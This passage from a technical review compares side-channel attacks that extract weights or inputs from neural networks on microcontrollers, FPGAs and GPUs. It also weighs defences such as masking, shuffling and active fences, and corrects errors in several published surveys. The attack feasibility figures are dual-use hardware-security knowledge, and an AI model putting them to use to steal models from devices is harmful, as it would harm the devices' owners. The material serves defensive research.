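| *BoMaNet*, MLP | 2.85 million to 2.94 million | 1,833 to 9,833 | 1,125 to 7,624 | 2 million, except in the input layer |
| *ModuloNET*, MLP | 2.91 million, almost unchanged | 1,833 to 5,635 | 1,125 to 5,009 | 2 million |
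| *ModuloNET*, CNN | 160,986 to 161,847 | 3,517 to 6,583 | 1,223 to 5,070 | 1 million |

*MaskedNet*'s abstract says that masking makes the network 2.8 times slower, but the cycle counts give a factor of about 2.3.

Masking in *BoMaNet* seems to add almost no delay, but the unprotected design already takes about 900 times as many cycles as the unprotected design in *MaskedNet*. Dubey and colleagues multiply area by cycles and get a product roughly 100 times as large for *BoMaNet* as for *MaskedNet*, which they attribute to *BoMaNet*'s more thorough masking. But the product is already about 68 times as large without masking, because the *BoMaNet* circuit adds one number at a time. Masking multiplies the product by about six in *BoMaNet* and five in *MaskedNet*, so masking everything may add less overhead than the 100-fold difference suggests.

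The leakage tests are stronger for the later designs. With the random numbers turned off, *BoMaNet* failed the t-test throughout the run. With them on, it stayed within the limit of 4.5 for 2 million traces, except in the input layer, where the chip loads pixels that are not yet masked. A second-order test of the whole circuit showed no leak in a million traces. But when Dubey and colleagues tested 32 copies of one masked AND gate, they found a clear second-order leak within 500,000 traces.

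Testing also takes a lot of time and storage. Recording *BoMaNet*'s 2 million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and computing a single t-test took another three days. Evaluations of masked AES can use 100 million traces, and recording that many for *BoMaNet* would take about a year. To keep the *ModuloNET* tests manageable, Dubey and colleagues shrank the hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 64, arguing that larger layers only repeat the same operations. They also proved mathematically that the main masked components are secure against an attacker who observes one wire at a time, even with glitches.

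The study excluded attackers who profile an identical device, so neither the tests nor the proofs cover them. If a design masks only the inputs, such an attacker could build templates of the weights as the chip loads them.

Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) report in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* that adding shuffling to a masked circuit impedes a straightforward second-order attack. With improved adders, masking alone raised the product of area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4.

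Chip makers may find even these overheads hard to accept. Potluri and Koushanfar conclude that most defences make a design many times larger or slower, when designers would tolerate only a few percent. In their comparison, a masked accelerator by Maji and colleagues takes 1.64 times the area and 1.4 times as long, which is low next to the FPGA designs, but it uses 5.5 times the power. Few of the other masking studies listed there report power.

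### Shuffling and masking on small processors

A microcontroller can add up a neuron's products in any order, so it can choose a new order for every run. The total stays the same with integers but changes slightly with floating-point numbers because of rounding.

Suppose an attack on one product in a neuron with 784 inputs normally needs 1,000 traces. If shuffling makes that product equally likely to occur at any of 784 moments, the correlation at each moment falls to 1/784 of its original value, and the attack needs about 615 million traces. Recording them would take almost five months at 50 traces a second, roughly the speed in *CSI NN*. But an attacker who can locate all 784 multiplications can add up their measurements. The correlation then falls only to 1/28 of its original value, and the attack needs 784,000 traces, which take less than four and a half hours to record. Shuffling hinders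 attacks on partial sums more, because a partial sum depends on which products the chip has already added.

The shuffled order also has to stay secret. If the routine that chooses it leaks, the attacker can put the pieces of each trace back in sequence. Ganesan and colleagues therefore moved the shuffling from software into a small hardware unit inside the processor. According to Potluri and Koushanfar, this adds 0.56% to the running time, 2.46% to the area and 3.28% to the power, a tiny fraction of the overhead of masking.

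Random delays also add little overhead. Breier and colleagues used them to disguise the running times of activation functions on a microcontroller, with an overhead that Potluri and Koushanfar put at 2.6% to 11%. This makes it harder to recognise a function from its duration, but the multiplications still leak. An attacker can often undo delays by realigning the traces, as Horváth and colleagues did on a GPU, and added noise averages out over enough traces. Defenders can still argue that shuffling, delays and noise slow the attack, perhaps enough to make it uneconomic.

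Masking in software gives stronger protection but adds more overhead. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022) reports that masking makes a network two to five times slower. In *ARMOR* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues masked the activation function and the final choice of the highest score in a binarized neural network, and reported 42% better performance than the best earlier software masking. Its published code measures a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on a desktop processor. So in 2026, researchers were still working out how to protect small binarized networks against first-order attacks.

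A masked processor would be more flexible than a circuit built for one network. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues designed a coprocessor that does the masking in hardware and lets developers write the network in C or C++ (*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*). They tested it with a million traces.

### Neighbours on a shared FPGA

A cloud provider that gives each customer a whole FPGA loses the savings from sharing. The provider can instead inspect each customer's circuit for voltage sensors before loading it. Ring oscillators are fairly easy to spot because their loops contain no register, but a time-to-digital converter looks much like an ordinary adder.

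Krautter and colleagues proposed an "active fence" in 2019, a strip of circuits between two tenants that draws current irregularly to mask the victim's signal. They tested it with AES, so its effect on attacks against neural networks is uncertain. The fence works only if its current varies. A steady drain can even help the attacker, as Moini and colleagues' extra ring oscillators did.

Masking should also help against on-chip sensors, and Dubey and colleagues assume an attacker who may measure power remotely. However, their tests used equipment attached to the board, and they aimed to protect the weights. A user's picture is still exposed while the chip loads it, as the leak in *BoMaNet*'s input layer shows. For *ModuloNET*, they also tested a version that reads each pixel once and splits it immediately, and the input layer no longer leaked after that step. Without such a change, a neighbour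 could still see the outline of an image in the line buffer, even if the network's weights are well protected.

### What a GPU user can change

A GPU user can't add balanced logic or rewire an adder, and libraries such as TensorRT choose the instructions. Countermeasures can therefore change only the network, its inputs or the way the program runs. Giving the GPU more work offers little protection, as Horváth and colleagues found when they had it process 16 inputs together.

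Restricting the inputs may help more, since the attacks in *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* mostly needed chosen inputs to isolate 8-bit weights. Isolating them would be much harder in a product that accepts images only from its own camera, except in a first layer with a single input channel, where random inputs are enough.

The user could also shuffle the order of the kernels within a layer. This doesn't change the result if the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so a program could load the weights in a new order before each run. If a kernel could land in any of 32 distinct positions in the trace, an attack that takes 300,000 traces would need about 300 million, or some 100 days of recording at the speed on the Jetson Orin Nano. An attacker who combined the signal from all 32 positions would need about 10 million traces, or three days. These figures are estimates based on the same arithmetic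 as for microcontrollers, not measurements.

Masking is much harder to add from outside. The user could run each layer twice, once on each set of shares, but the Orin Nano's fast multipliers take 8-bit inputs. Shares that wrap around at 256 recover a layer's total only modulo 256, and the totals are far larger than that. Wider shares would have to be split into pieces to fit the multipliers.

The vendor's compiler also decides which register holds which value. If one share overwrites the other in a register, the bits that flip are those that are 1 in the secret. In the earlier example, replacing 0011 with 0101 flips two bits, which is the Hamming weight of the secret, 6. A program whose source code looks correctly masked can therefore leak when it runs, and the user may have no way to prevent it.

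Isolating the program in a protected area of the processor doesn't solve this, because the chip still has to multiply the real weights there. Potluri and Koushanfar report that running a whole network this way makes it about ten times slower. They list almost 50 defences for neural network hardware but describe none that anyone has tested against DPA on a GPU. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that new hardware such as Tensor Cores reaches the market before researchers fully understand how it leaks, so the gap may widen. For now, a GPU user's main protection is to keep attackers physically away from the device, as Nvidia advised.

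## How the surveys classify and compare the attacks

At least seven surveys published since 2021 cover side-channel attacks on neural networks. Many papers appear in several of them, but the surveys differ in what counts as a side channel, which chips are included and how networks are labeled. Two surveys can therefore give opposite answers about whether most attacks target serial or parallel hardware.

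### What each survey includes

Méndez Real and Salvador wrote the earliest of the seven surveys, in 2021. It covers passive attacks that measure power or electromagnetic emission on microcontrollers and FPGAs, but not GPUs. Its main table describes 13 papers in 11 rows. Horváth and colleagues (2024) add GPUs and list 27 attacks, but include only those that require someone near the device. Moini and colleagues recovered images with a voltage sensor inside a shared FPGA, which doesn't require anyone nearby, so their attack has a row in the 2021 table but only a citation under related work in the 2024 survey.

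Two surveys from 2022 have a wider scope. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, sorts side channels into three classes by where the attacker gets information: caches or cores that programs share, traffic between a chip and its external memory, and physical measurements. It describes only a few attacks in the third class. *Electrical-Level Attacks on CPUs, FPGAs, and GPUs*, by Mahmoud, Lenders and Stojilović, covers side channels, fault injection and RowHammer attacks on any application, not only neural networks. In a RowHammer attack, a program flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. All of these attacks work at the electrical level, where the mechanism usually doesn't depend on the type of chip, so Mahmoud and colleagues ask whether an attack on one chip could extend to others in the same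 system.

Potluri and Koushanfar (2024) surveyed works on all methods of stealing a model from hardware and on the defences against them. Side channels account for 54% of these works, obfuscation (deliberately disguising a design) for 12% and fault injection for 7%. The survey does not cover attacks that recover only an input to the model.

Mohammadi and colleagues chose their studies by drawing up a list of leakage sources from earlier surveys. For each source they picked founding or highly cited papers, then recent ones, then papers that added other kinds of hardware. This gave them 30 to 40 studies, mostly from 2020 to 2025. Because they selected for variety, their survey is a good introduction to the field, but readers can't use it to judge how common each kind of attack is. The journal version is dated 2025, although the preprint appeared in July 2026.

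The seventh survey, by Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (December 2025), sorts power attacks by the application they target, such as neural networks. The table compares the other six.

| Survey | Papers included | What the authors compare | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méndez Real and Salvador | Passive power and emission attacks on unprotected networks | Goal, network, data set, chip, technique, attacker's knowledge | Attacks are hard to compare because assumptions, targets and metrics differ |
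| Liu, Zuzak and colleagues | Examples from three classes of side channel | Source of the leak, available defences | Some kinds of attack have no countermeasure |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Electrical attacks on any application | Type of attack, chip, how chips share a system | Combining chips can create new weaknesses |
| Horváth and colleagues | All physical attacks known to the authors | Goal, starting knowledge, network, chip, sequence of steps | Copying all the weights of a large network is not yet practical |
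| Potluri and Koushanfar | Attacks and defences, 2017 to 2023 | Serial or parallel hardware, type of attack, what the attacker steals | Research concentrates on serial hardware, but most products are parallel |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | 30 to 40 representative studies | Source of the leak, access, chip, goal | New AI hardware reaches the market before anyone fully understands its leaks |

### Steps and starting knowledge

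Horváth and colleagues describe each attack as a path through numbered stages. In stage 1, the attacker reads layers from the trace by SPA. In stage 2, the attacker infers the rest of the architecture by comparing the trace with common designs (2a), by finding settings consistent across the whole network (2b), or by deriving some settings from others (2c). In stage 3, the attacker recovers the weights by DPA, and in stage 4, an input, either by DPA (4a) or by a rougher analysis of the signal (4b).

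*CSI NN*, the microcontroller attack by Batina and colleagues, goes through stages 1, 2a and 3. Dubey and colleagues' attack on a binarized network consists of stage 3 alone, because they assume that the attacker knows the architecture. This notation makes missing stages easy to see. For example, using Dubey's method on a network with an unknown architecture would require stages 1 and 2 from another attack on a similar chip.

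The notation doesn't show whether the attacker needs a second device. Horváth and colleagues assume every attacker has one, identical to the target, for profiling. But Dubey and colleagues recovered weights without one, while Li and colleagues needed a second board to recover all the weights in their 3×3 grid. This could determine whether a thief can buy a single product or must obtain two copies of a custom chip. Méndez Real and Salvador keep the distinction by treating profiling as a separate category.

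Neither survey cleanly separates attacks that require known inputs from those that require chosen ones. Méndez Real and Salvador list all the weight attacks they cover under "control on inputs", although Dubey's and Yoshida's only require the attacker to know the inputs. In their table, Horváth and colleagues mark weight attacks only as having known inputs, although they mention in the text that Gongye and colleagues had to choose theirs. The difference matters because someone who can see what a camera is filming knows the inputs but can't set three of every four values to zero, as the attacks on 8-bit GPU weights require.

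### The 27 attacks by chip and network

Horváth and colleagues list 27 attacks, of which 12 recover only an architecture, four recover only an input and 11 recover weights. Four of the 11 weight attacks recover the architecture first. The survey lists eight of the weight attacks under FPGAs, two under CPUs and one under GPUs. Five of the six GPU attacks recover only an architecture, compared with three of the 13 on FPGAs and four of the eight on CPUs.

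The next table shows the number of attacks for each type of network, using the survey's labels. The number in brackets is how many of those attacks recover weights. Two attacks each appear in two columns because they cover two types of network.

| Platform | MLP | CNN | BNN | Attacks in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, including microcontrollers | 6 (2) | 3 (0) | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
| FPGA | 3 (3) | 5 (2) | 6 (4) | 13 (8) |
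| GPU | 1 (0) | 5 (1) | 0 (0) | 6 (1) |

By these labels, nobody had attacked a binarized network on a CPU or GPU, recovered a CNN's weights from a CPU, or recovered an MLP's weights from a GPU. FPGAs seem to be by far the most thoroughly tested for weight extraction. However, several labels conflict with other surveys or with the original papers.

### Conflicting labels

The clearest mistake concerns *Leaky Nets*, by Maji and colleagues. Horváth and colleagues list it as a DPA attack on an FPGA, Méndez Real and Salvador as an SPA attack on microcontrollers, and Potluri and Koushanfar as an attack on a CPU. The attack targeted three small processors and combined timing with SPA, so Méndez Real and Salvador's 2021 survey is right. This correction leaves seven weight attacks on FPGAs and three on CPUs. Ten of the 11 weight attacks therefore used DPA, although Horváth and colleagues state that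 all of them did.

All three surveys label Maji's network a CNN, and two of them also list a BNN. But the weights came from a two-layer perceptron, so a label can be wrong even when the surveys agree on it.

For Yoshida and colleagues' papers of 2020 and 2021, Horváth and colleagues list the network as an MLP. Méndez Real and Salvador call it a systolic array in one table, and in another they list it under CNNs with the note "systolic array only". The array didn't run a network, so the target was neither an MLP nor a CNN. The MLP label may come from a 2019 experiment in which Yoshida's group attacked a three-layer MLP on an FPGA and recovered 19 of 20 eight-bit weights from its electromagnetic emission.

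The 2024 survey classifies Wei and colleagues' target as a CNN, and the 2021 survey classifies it as a BNN. Both labels are correct because the network was a binarized CNN. "CNN" and "MLP" describe how the neurons connect, whereas "BNN" describes the numbers they use, so the categories overlap. Dubey's BNN, for example, is a binarized MLP because its layers are fully connected.

The surveys also disagree about what Wei's attacker knows. Méndez Real and Salvador label the attack white-box and state in their table that the attacker knows the network's parameters. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues write that the attacker doesn't need these parameters, which matches the original paper.

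Horváth and colleagues classify the attack by Yu and colleagues as extracting only the architecture, while the surveys of 2021 and of Potluri and Koushanfar list weight recovery as well. Méndez Real and Salvador's description of the attack supports the narrower classification. Yu's team trained their copy on the target's outputs, so its weights needn't resemble the target's. Across several networks, the largest with 23 layers, the copies lost between 1.1% and 26.2% in accuracy. Such a wide range would be odd if the attack had read the weights from the chip.

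Attacks on shared hardware can reveal a network's parameters as well as its structure. Méndez Real and Salvador cite a 2020 attack in which Gongye and colleagues recovered a CNN's parameters by monitoring the cache of an ordinary PC processor. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues argue that attacks on shared caches and cores reveal only a network's structure, because its weights don't usually affect how the program runs. Their claim is true of the attacks they describe, but not of shared hardware in general.

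The most misleading description is Mohammadi and colleagues' account of a survey by Horváth and colleagues. They present the survey as an attack that recovers architecture, weights and inputs, and say that Horváth's team evaluated it on a commercial Xilinx accelerator. Elsewhere they cite it as evidence that DPA can recover the weights of a convolution layer. But Horváth's team extracted no weights from the Xilinx chip, which it used only to compare kernel shapes and identify handwritten digits. The survey's discussion of weights is based on other groups' attacks and a simulation.

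Mohammadi and colleagues also report that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models from an accelerator through power analysis. If this is right, it is more than most FPGA attacks in this field have achieved. But their one sentence on it doesn't give the number of layers, weights or traces, so a reader can't tell whether "full" means every weight of a realistic network or the nine weights of a small array.

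### The count after correction

The next table sorts the same 11 weight attacks by what the researchers attacked. A note marks the attacks on binary weights, replacing the BNN column.

| Platform | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Multiplier array without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Batina; Joud; Maji (one version binary) | Batina | None |
| FPGA | Dubey (binary) | Regazzoni (binary); Yli-Mäyry (binary); Gongye | Yoshida (two papers); Li |
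| GPU | None | *BarraCUDA* | None |

Two of the four empty cells were empty only because of labeling. *CSI NN* includes a CNN on a microcontroller, although Horváth and colleagues list only its MLP, and *Leaky Nets* includes a binary network on a microcontroller. The GPU cell for fully connected networks is borderline because the revised version of *BarraCUDA* recovers weights from a single fully connected layer, which is only part of an MLP.

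No attack in the survey targets a binarized network on a GPU. This may be because the memory and computation that binarization saves matter less on a GPU, rather than because such an attack would be difficult.

FPGAs no longer have a clear lead once the attacks are sorted this way. Of the seven remaining FPGA papers, three attack arrays that don't run a network, and one of these is an extended version of another, according to Méndez Real and Salvador. Three more recover binary weights, where there are few guesses to test. The remaining attack, by Gongye and colleagues, targets multi-bit weights in a working CNN. *BarraCUDA* did the same on a GPU, so the count for ordinary networks is one to one rather than eight to one. Both attacks recovered only some of the weights.

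### Serial or parallel

Potluri and Koushanfar's 64% share for serial hardware covers both attacks and defences. The share is almost the same in their table of 37 side-channel attacks, where they mark 24 (65%) as not involving parallel execution.

Those 24 include all eight attacks they list under FPGAs, even though they describe FPGAs elsewhere as parallel hardware. Two of the eight are by Dubey and colleagues, whose *MaskedNet* adder tree is highly parallel. The 24 also include two attacks on custom accelerators, one of them apparently Gongye's attack on the AMD accelerator, which is also parallel.

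If all ten of these attacks counted as parallel, the serial share would fall to 14 of 37, or 38%. The right figure probably lies in between, since some FPGA circuits compute one product at a time. The conclusion that most research concerns serial hardware depends on how FPGAs are classified.

Counting FPGAs as serial hardware has an even larger effect on the list by Horváth and colleagues. Once Maji's attack is classified correctly, nine of the 27 attacks (33%) target CPUs or microcontrollers. If the 12 attacks on FPGAs also counted as serial, the serial share would be 78%.

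The surveys also have different rules for including papers. Seven of the 15 CPU attacks in Potluri and Koushanfar's table involve a physical measurement. Most of the others exploit caches or other shared parts of a processor, and Horváth and colleagues exclude such attacks. They do include attacks on inputs, which Potluri and Koushanfar leave out. Each survey therefore contains papers that the other's rules exclude, and those papers are not spread evenly across the types of chip.

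Despite their different rules, the two surveys agree on the share of attacks that recover weights, once both count an attack that recovers weights and architecture under both headings. Potluri and Koushanfar report that 81% of works steal an architecture and 19% steal parameters. In their table, 30 of the 37 attacks recover an architecture, and the other seven recover weights alone. Eight of the 30 also recover weights, which the 19% leaves out, so the full count is 15 of 37, or 41%. In the list by Horváth and colleagues, it is 11 of 27, also 41%.

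The surveys also largely agree about GPUs. The difference is that Horváth and colleagues include *BarraCUDA*, which first appeared in 2023 and recovers weights, while none of the six GPU attacks listed by Potluri and Koushanfar does. The omission matters because Potluri and Koushanfar describe extracting weights from parallel hardware as an open problem. They argue that in extremely parallel hardware, each weight's activity acts as noise when an attacker measures any other weight, leaving no correlation to find. *BarraCUDA* had already found weak correlations of this kind on a GPU.

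These counts measure what researchers have tried and published, not how vulnerable each chip is. Mahmoud and colleagues also find more research on CPUs and FPGAs than on GPUs, across all kinds of electrical attack. A researcher can build a nine-unit array on an FPGA, slow its clock and know what every register holds. None of that is possible on a commercial GPU, so the smaller number of GPU attacks could be due as much to the difficulty of studying GPUs as to their resistance to attack.

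### Numbers that change between papers

Surveys also lose information when they copy a result without its unit or conditions. Méndez Real and Salvador's 2021 survey gives the average weight error in *CSI NN* as 0.0025%, but the original figure is an absolute difference of 0.0025. For a weight of 0.05, that is an error of 5%, which is 2,000 times the survey's figure.

The two trace counts in *MaskedNet*, 45,000 and 200, have caused similar confusion. Méndez Real and Salvador give both for the unprotected network without explaining that they come from different experiments. They then judge the defence against only the 200, which makes the protected version look at least 500 times harder to attack, although for the adder tree the tests support a factor of only about two.

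They also list Yoshida and colleagues as needing 100,000 traces to recover nine weights, but the 2021 paper reports at most 50,000 for either array. The higher number may come from the earlier version of the paper.

Méndez Real and Salvador write in their survey that the voltage sensor in Moini and colleagues' attack must be next to the victim's circuit, but the attack also worked from the opposite side of the chip. A cloud provider that relied on the survey might try to protect customers by placing their circuits far apart, which would help much less than expected.

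### What a comparable report would state

Méndez Real and Salvador found that very few papers identify the exact network and code they tested, although both can change the results considerably. Papers usually give the number of traces, but rarely the storage or computation an attack requires. Méndez Real and Salvador call for common attack scenarios and metrics.

| What to state | Why readers need it |
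|---|---|
| The chip, the part of it that ran each layer, the clock speed and any changes to the board | A slowed-down clock or an opened package makes measuring easier |
| The network, its number format, and the code or circuit design | "BNN" alone doesn't reveal whether the layers are convolutional, and "FPGA" doesn't reveal how many units run at once |
| Whether the attacker knows the inputs or chooses them, and whether they need a second device | The same attack may be easy for a device's owner and impossible for an eavesdropper |
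| How many weights the researchers attacked, how many they recovered and from which layers | One plotted weight and a complete layer can otherwise look like the same result |
| The typical error, the largest error and the rule for success | An average can hide a few badly wrong weights |
| Total runs on every device, recording time, storage and computing time | The number of traces leaves out averaging, profiling and analysis |
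| How an attacker would check the result | An attacker can't compare a recovered weight with the secret one |

Mahmoud and colleagues describe the Zynq UltraScale+, a family of Xilinx chips that can combine a processor, an FPGA and a GPU in one package. Several groups have used the ZCU104 board, which carries a chip from this family. If a report names only the board, readers can't tell which part ran the network or what the other parts were doing during the measurement.

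The choice of error measure also depends on the attacker's goal. For an exact copy, Potluri and Koushanfar propose the largest difference between any true weight θ and its recovered value θ̂:

max |θ − θ̂|

By this measure, a copy with one badly wrong weight scores worse than one whose weights are all slightly wrong, even if the first copy classifies images better. For an attacker who wants a working product, Potluri and Koushanfar instead compare the outputs of the original network, f(x), and the copy, f̂(x), on the original training data. If the copy must also reproduce the original's mistakes, they require f(x) = f̂(x) for every possible input. Nobody can test every input, because even a 28×28 greyscale image has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Researchers can only report the share of matching answers on a stated set of inputs. That set should include unusual inputs, because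 two networks can agree on ordinary images and differ on unusual ones.

Méndez Real and Salvador point out that many published measures are useful only to researchers who already know what the attack is meant to recover. One of these, the number of correct weights, is the right measure for comparing laboratory results, but an attacker would have to judge the copied model by whether its outputs match the target's. Reporting both measures would show whether an attacker could tell that the attack had worked.

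Li and colleagues recovered all nine 8-bit weights of a 3×3 array running at 1.5 MHz on a SAKURA-G board. They used known inputs, the circuit's design, 60,000 traces from the target and 120,000 from a second board. The table by Horváth and colleagues lists this attack as differential power analysis (DPA) on a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 8-bit integers on an FPGA, by an attacker who knows the inputs and the architecture. The entry omits the array's size, the slow clock and the number of traces, and it lists an MLP although the researchers never ran one.
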